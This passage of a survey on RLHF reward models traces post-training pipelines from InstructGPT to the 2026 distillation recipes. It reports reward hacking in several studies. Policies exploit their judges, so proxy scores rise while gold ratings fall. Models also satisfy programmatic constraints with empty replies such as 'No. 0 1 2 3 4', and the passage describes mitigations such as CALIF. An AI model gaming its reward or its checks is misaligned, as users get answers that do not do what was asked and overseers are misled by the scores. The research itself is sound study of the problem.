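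Results from other tasks suggest diminishing returns from larger reward models. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images, using judges of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The model's average score on one test rose from 69.6 before training to 73.1, 75.1, 76.0 and 76.9 with successively larger judges. In *RANGER* (2026), which trains an agent to retrieve information from graphs, results improved greatly when the judge grew from 8 to 24 billion parameters but only slightly from 24 to 128 billion. The smallest judge scored most generously and the largest most strictly. Returns may also depend on the task, since Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped with mathematics but not with chat.

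### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues varied the size of both the reward model and the policy on a creative writing task. The reward models were generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. All were Qwen3 models. At each step of online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and trained on the judge's preferences. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

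The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which had also supplied the training labels for the other judges. The researchers saved stories from the policy every 10 steps, had the gold judge compare them, and converted the results into Elo ratings.

When judges answered directly, without written reasoning, policies kept improving as the judge got larger, even once it was larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the average rating of the five best snapshots was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. Judges that reasoned in writing also became more useful with size, but less steadily, and the rating fell from 1,488 with an 8-billion-parameter judge to 1,437 with 14 billion.

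The researchers fitted a simple formula to all 16 runs in their main comparison. With direct judges, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and each doubling of the policy's size with a gain of about 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were about 116 and 119 points. The formula has six coefficients for 16 results, so it summarizes these runs but is a poor basis for predicting others.

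With 12 billion parameters to divide between the policy and the judge, the better split depended on the kind of judge. With direct judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 for the opposite split. With reasoning judges, the split with the larger judge scored higher, at 1,488 compared with 1,402.

Among policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge, each increase in policy size brought a higher rating. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy had the highest peak but reached it at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. They may also just reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, since Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked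 at almost the same KL divergence.

Training the judge on the gold judge's labels also made a large difference. When the policy and the direct judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's peak rating was 961 with a trained judge and 476 with an untrained one.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but training with the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

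| Policy | Judge | Direct judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight intervals excluded zero. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This is the same overoptimization that occurs with ordinary reward models.

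Extra training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the policy trained with the 300-step judge was worse.

The study has several limits. The gold judge is a learned model, and the researchers checked its agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories, not on the policies' later output. It also answers directly, like the judges that did better. Each result comes from a single training run, and the intervals do not cover variation between runs. The two kinds of judge differed in training method, so the result does not show that reasoning itself was harmful.

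A check with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was inconclusive. It chose the stories from policies trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). A policy could also have serious faults despite a high gold rating. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a direct judge began with the same line.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it gives a score. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores, then used these judges to train policies with GRPO. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters led to severe reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, while a reasoning judge with 4 billion led to high scores from the gold judge.

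The policy had learned a form of answer that got high scores from the gold judge without doing what the user asked. GPT-4.1 also rated these answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing prompts. The gold judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, so using a judge larger than the policy does not guarantee that the policy can't exploit it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues found that training their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, was not enough, and that the judges also had to learn from the gold judge's written reasoning. In both studies, the judges that performed better also matched the gold judge in whether they used reasoning, which may explain part of each result.

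### Why accuracy and usefulness differ

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two answers it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a policy is likely to write.

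Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, from A (the best) to D (the worst). The policy writes A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D. Two reward models, P and Q, give these scores:

| Answer | Policy's probability | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| D | Almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

P ranks all six pairs correctly, and Q gets only B against C wrong. But nearly all of P's range separates D from the other answers, which doesn't help a policy that never writes D. Among the answers the policy does write, A scores only 0.02 above the average of 0.98 under P, but 0.57 above the average of 0.43 under Q. The reward variance is about 0.0003 under P and 0.16 under Q.

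In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, the update to each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage. After one update with a step size of 1, the probability of A rises from 33.3% to 33.6% with P and to 39.9% with Q, so the less accurate reward model improves the policy more, at least at first.

Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

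One experiment tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. It compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of data with a sixth, made by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs, training with one of the five models worked better than training with the gold reward itself.

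After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's own answers was −0.28. It was negative partly because the researchers had included a perfectly accurate model designed to train the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy was inaccurate, and training with it raised its own score the most without a matching rise in the gold reward. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because policies trained with inaccurate reward models reach their limit sooner and may then get worse. The best of the four reward models differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

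The training algorithm can reduce the problem of low variance. In the example, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives A an advantage of 1.22 with P and 1.41 with Q, so P's disadvantage nearly disappears. But according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the division also magnifies noise when scores are close together. If P's gaps of 0.02 were random errors, GRPO would amplify them as if they were real differences. With a learned reward, leaving out the division improved both quality and variety.

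Some errors in a reward model can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers. Suppose it writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and a bad one 39% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.37. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage (its reward minus this average) gives an update of 0.0063 for the excellent answer and 0.138 for the mediocre one, about 22 times as large. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive update.

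Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that weight errors by how much harm they do. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

An average error rate also doesn't show which pairs a reward model gets wrong. Raychev and colleagues note that a wrong label changes the policy more on some pairs than on others, and that the relevant pairs come from a policy that keeps changing. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained with the smaller model, Qwen3-14B. When it was trained with the larger RRM-32B, its reward rose steadily, but its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

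Specialized training can also outweigh both size and benchmark accuracy. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model for programming scored 78.8 on RM-Bench, while a general 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 81.5. Yet the policy trained with the smaller model averaged 35.4 on coding benchmarks, compared with 29.3 for the one trained with the Skywork model. Size still helped within the CodeScaler series, where the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average to 38.6.

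Benchmark accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. In the four-answer example, P would always pick the best answer available, while Q would pick C over B whenever A was missing. Malik and colleagues found the same difference with RewardBench 2. Its scores were a good guide to best-of-n results, while for PPO and similar algorithms a good score was necessary but not sufficient for good results. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy and data instead of using the finished model.

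## What later systems kept, changed and dropped

The main systems that followed InstructGPT still begin with supervised fine-tuning and then train on preferences or rewards. OpenAI and Meta at first relied on people to compare outputs, but later developers did much of the judging with language models and programs that check answers.

### OpenAI's products after the paper

OpenAI said only that it used a "similar but slightly different" training method for the InstructGPT models on its API. The difference was large for text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained it by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on highly scored answers from its models. This method kept the human ratings but dropped the reward model and PPO.

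OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28, 2022, returning to the published recipe by training the model with PPO against a reward model. AlpacaFarm and LIMA later used it as a baseline under the name DaVinci003. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for it, so the company knew the process but also had an interest in the product.

Outside researchers widely assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, and some blamed RLHF for its repetitive answers. The model was actually trained with supervised learning on selected answers, so this method can evidently lead to repetition too, although the model may have copied the repetition from earlier models whose answers were in its training data.

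Scale had text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003 classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model was more than 30% more accurate than the older one, and roughly matched the score the older model got with examples. The newer model also wrote about 65% more text in response to the same prompts. When Scale asked for one-sentence summaries, it averaged 42 words and the older model 23.

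Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said text-davinci-003 gets higher human ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. This fits the view that RLHF mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested six models on 21 datasets and found that their language understanding did not improve steadily from one model to the next. It reports that RLHF made answers more human-like but weakened performance on some tasks. OpenAI may have changed other things between these models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

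ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two days after text-davinci-003, applied the recipe to conversation. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) says that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO against the resulting reward models and repeated the process several times.

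Later systems also kept familiar weaknesses. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to overoptimization and to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive. It also said confident false answers were hard to fix because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Later developers tried to supply one for tasks whose answers can be checked.

### Llama 2 and a million comparisons

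*Llama 2* (2023) gives a much fuller account of Meta's pipeline for training chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. The team began with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked variety and quality. They got better results by setting aside millions of those examples and using a smaller set that Meta's own annotators wrote, and they stopped collecting these at 27,540. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing responses.

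For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. Meta used pairs rather than longer rankings like InstructGPT's to collect as many different prompts as possible. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. Before each round of training, it gathered new comparisons with the latest model so that the reward model stayed accurate on that model's answers.

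Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-step scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Meta built this into the reward model's loss by adding a margin, m, which is larger for clearer preferences:

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l − m)

In the earlier example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gave a loss of 0.37. With a margin of 1, the same scores give a loss of 0.80, so training pushes them further apart. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had rated significantly different, but on only 54.7% of those they had rated negligibly different. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%.

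When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, OpenAI had favored helpfulness in InstructGPT's training data. Meta instead collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each. During PPO, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A guide to making a bomb would therefore earn a low reward however helpful it was.

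This arrangement depends on the safety model detecting unsafe answers. In Meta's test, at the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Specializing also helped more on helpfulness than on safety. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

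Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. The early versions used only rejection sampling. After the fourth, Meta also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem.

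Meta added a technique called Ghost Attention for instructions that should last a whole conversation, such as "act as Oscar Wilde". The first RLHF models tended to forget these after a few turns. Meta attached the instruction to every user message and had the latest model answer. It then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the final answer, excluding the earlier replies from the loss. This taught the model to act as if the user had kept repeating the instruction. The model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns and also followed instructions that were not in this training data, such as always answering with a haiku.

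In human evaluations on about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts didn't cover coding or reasoning, where Llama 2's base model was weaker than GPT-3.5 on some tests.

### Tülu 3 and the move away from human judges

By late 2024, an open project could use much of this recipe without paying people to compare answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built the *Tülu 3* models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released them with their data and code. The prompts came from public datasets, including real conversations with chatbots, and from GPT-4o. To vary GPT-4o's prompts, the researchers asked it to write as different invented people, using about 250,000 short descriptions of them.

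After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers sampled four answers to each prompt from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The choice of judge made little difference, as policies trained on labels from five different language models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.

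Some preference pairs specifically targeted instruction following. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, then answered the new version. That answer became the rejected response to the original prompt because it didn't meet all the original constraints. Adding close to 20,000 such pairs significantly raised IFEval scores.

Lambert and colleagues trained on the comparisons with a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. PPO reached a slightly lower average score without much tuning. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one.

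The researchers brought PPO back for a last stage, which they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer. An answer that passes gets a reward of 10, and any other answer gets 0. Half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions with constraints that code could check. Adding a reward model's score to the check made the results noisier, so the researchers left it out. They still used a reward model to initialize PPO's value function, because that worked best.

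The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. IFEval-OOD is a test with 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
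| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Most of the improvement came from preference training, and RLVR added a little more in the areas it targeted. Some runs went further, reaching 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell, so overoptimization can also happen when the reward doesn't come from a learned model.

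### Constraints that a program can check

The low scores on IFEval-OOD raise doubts about what IFEval measures. IFEval has 25 templates for constraints, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword, and a short program checks whether a response meets each one. Developers can generate as many training prompts as they want from the same templates, as the Tülu 3 team did. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

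Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench to test whether this skill carries over to new constraints. It attaches 58 of them, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 unpublished prompts from real users. Leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers take the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as evidence that models had overfitted to IFEval's templates. Part of the gap must also come from difficulty, since they chose the new constraints to be challenging.

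Training on more kinds of constraint helps with unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 training constraints that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, combined them with IFEval's and attached several to each prompt. They then trained the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B with GRPO, giving credit for each constraint an answer met. This raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on IFBench's constraints about particular words rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

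Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFBench prompts have at most two. The range of numbers used in the constraints also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

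The same training made the answers less appealing. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. The paper gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models write a decent recipe but repeat words, while models trained on checkable constraints tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe's quality.

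Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade experiments had the opposite problem. Training on a preference reward model improved chat but lowered IFEval scores. Each reward leaves out something the other measures, so optimizing only one can make answers worse in ways it doesn't measure.

### Satisfying the check without answering

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of frontier models on IFBench in which three language models rated, from 1 to 10, how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. One request required the answer to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which got full credit from the program that checked the constraint but a quality rating of 2.00. Its answer to the same request without the constraint was rated 9.33.

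Models that met more constraints tended to have lower quality ratings. All of the models answered the plain requests well, so the problem was not a lack of ability. The clearest evidence about training comes from three OLMo 3 models, each compared before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. All three met more constraints afterward but gave worse answers. That stage also included other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be responsible for the whole decline.

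Yoon and colleagues then trained five smaller models on checkable constraints alone, which isolates the effect better. On average, the models satisfied the constraints in 44.9% of IFBench prompts, up from 27.0%, but the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

They explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y|x, c) = p(c|y, x) × p(y|x) / p(c|x)

The denominator is the same for every answer. The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which the reward leaves out. For a reply of five bare numbers, the first factor is high and the second is very low.

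Rewarding the second factor directly doesn't work either. When the researchers added an answer's average log-probability per token to the reward, models learned to repeat predictable phrases. Their alternative, CALIF, rewards answers whose average falls within a moderate range. Before training, the reference model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, given the request alone, set the lower and upper limits of the range.

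Suppose the limits for a request are −1.2 and −0.6, and an answer meets two of three constraints, for a basic reward of 0.67. If its average log-probability is −0.9, it gets a bonus of 0.1, for a total of 0.77. At −1.5, it keeps the 0.67 but gets no bonus. At −0.4, it is suspiciously predictable, so its total reward is 0.

With CALIF, the same five models satisfied the constraints on 34.6% of prompts and had an average quality rating of 4.59. They beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on other instruction-following tests, compared with 14 for ordinary constraint training. However, CALIF improved constraint satisfaction less than half as much as ordinary constraint training did. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and another language model supplied the quality ratings.

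Other developers add a language model to the code checks. *VerIF* (2025) uses one that reasons before judging a response, so training can also cover constraints on content and style. Its policy scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72.0 on CFBench, another test of constraints. Training without the language model lowered those scores to 74.7 and 59.0. Training without the code checks lowered the IFEval score to 81.7 or 76.2 in two variants, while CFBench stayed between 70 and 73. Removing the language model therefore lowered scores more than removing the code checks, even on IFEval, where code can check every constraint.

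### DeepSeek-R1 and the growth of reinforcement learning

Checking whether answers were correct became central in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to the base model, without demonstrations. According to Lambert's December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behavior for the main run. That run had four stages: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, and more reinforcement learning.

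Most of the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Rewards based on human preferences were used only in the final stage, to make the model more helpful in general use.

Reliable rewards let developers run reinforcement learning for much longer. InstructGPT's PPO stage used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Lambert compares reinforcement learning and pretraining for newer models in GPU-hours.

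| Model | Pretraining (millions of GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (millions of GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 |

Beam comes from Reflection AI and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines did not report how many GPUs it used, so the pretraining figure for Inkling is an estimate. GPU-hours also overstate the computation in reinforcement learning, because much of that time goes to generating answers. Even so, the change since 2022 is very large. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from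 67% to 7%.

Little of this growth seems to be for following simple instructions. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a November talk, includes figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took 2 minutes and one turn for an instruction-following task, compared with 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering task, in which the model edited files and ran programs.

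### Specialist teachers and the recipes of 2026

As the range of tasks grew, developers began to split training among several models. In the recipe Lambert presents as typical of 2026, a laboratory first applies supervised fine-tuning to one model. It then uses older kinds of post-training to turn copies of this model into specialists in different fields, and trains a single final model to learn from all the specialists. This last step is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that also use it.

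In on-policy distillation, the final model, or student, writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the log-ratio is ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.6, so training makes that token less likely at that point. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer. Learning from its own fresh answers also tends to limit forgetting.

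Separate teachers may also help with the conflict between chat quality and strict constraints, because developers can tune each teacher's reward without affecting the others. But many requests require both a good answer and an exact format, and developers still have to decide which teacher the student should follow for those.

Human preferences have a smaller and less direct role in these recipes. In Lambert's account of post-training, preference training is still one of the three main methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards, but either a reward model or a language model can do the scoring. In his November talk, Lambert says that developers rely heavily on language models as graders where no program can check the answer. Human preferences probably still influence the policy through the instructions developers write for these graders and the human feedback used to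 train them.

### Borrowing, resemblance and missing records

The table compares the pipelines by the same design choices.

| System | Source of prompts | Judge | Reward | Optimizer | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Customers and labelers | Labelers | One reward model | PPO | Mostly one |
| text-davinci-002 | Not disclosed | People | None, only highly rated answers to imitate | Supervised fine-tuning | Not disclosed |
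| ChatGPT (2022) | Trainers, plus InstructGPT's data | Trainers | Learned from rankings | PPO | Several |
| Llama 2 | Mainly annotators | Annotators | Separate models for helpfulness and safety | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Five |
| Tülu 3 | Public datasets and GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then programs | Preferences, then pass-or-fail checks | DPO, then PPO | One pass through the stages |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly problems with checkable answers | Programs, later also reward models | Correctness, with preferences added late | GRPO | Two stages of reinforcement learning |
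| Specialist recipe (2026) | Varies by specialty | Programs and language models | Different for each teacher | Reinforcement learning, then distillation | Several teachers, one student |

InstructGPT's influence is clearest where developers acknowledge borrowing from it, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. *Llama 2* takes its basic ranking loss from Ouyang and colleagues and its PPO method from Stiennon and colleagues, and says Anthropic's context distillation inspired Ghost Attention. Lambert and colleagues call InstructGPT a pioneer of the standard recipe and followed it in initializing the value function from a reward model.

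Other similarities are weaker evidence of InstructGPT's influence. Meta used the same PPO batch size (512 answers), minibatch size (64) and clip ratio (0.2) as InstructGPT, but 0.2 was already a common default for the clip ratio. DeepSeek-R1 also alternates supervised and reinforcement learning, but its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, came from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective when they introduced verifiable rewards, but they describe the method as a simpler form of earlier work in which models learned from their own correct solutions or from the results of running code.

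Too little is public about many commercial models to judge what they kept, changed or dropped. When OpenAI replaced its older instruction models with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it said only that it had trained the new one "similarly", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new language model InstructGPT-3.5*. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena. Lambert includes the latest GPT models among those that learn from specialist teachers but cites no OpenAI document for this.
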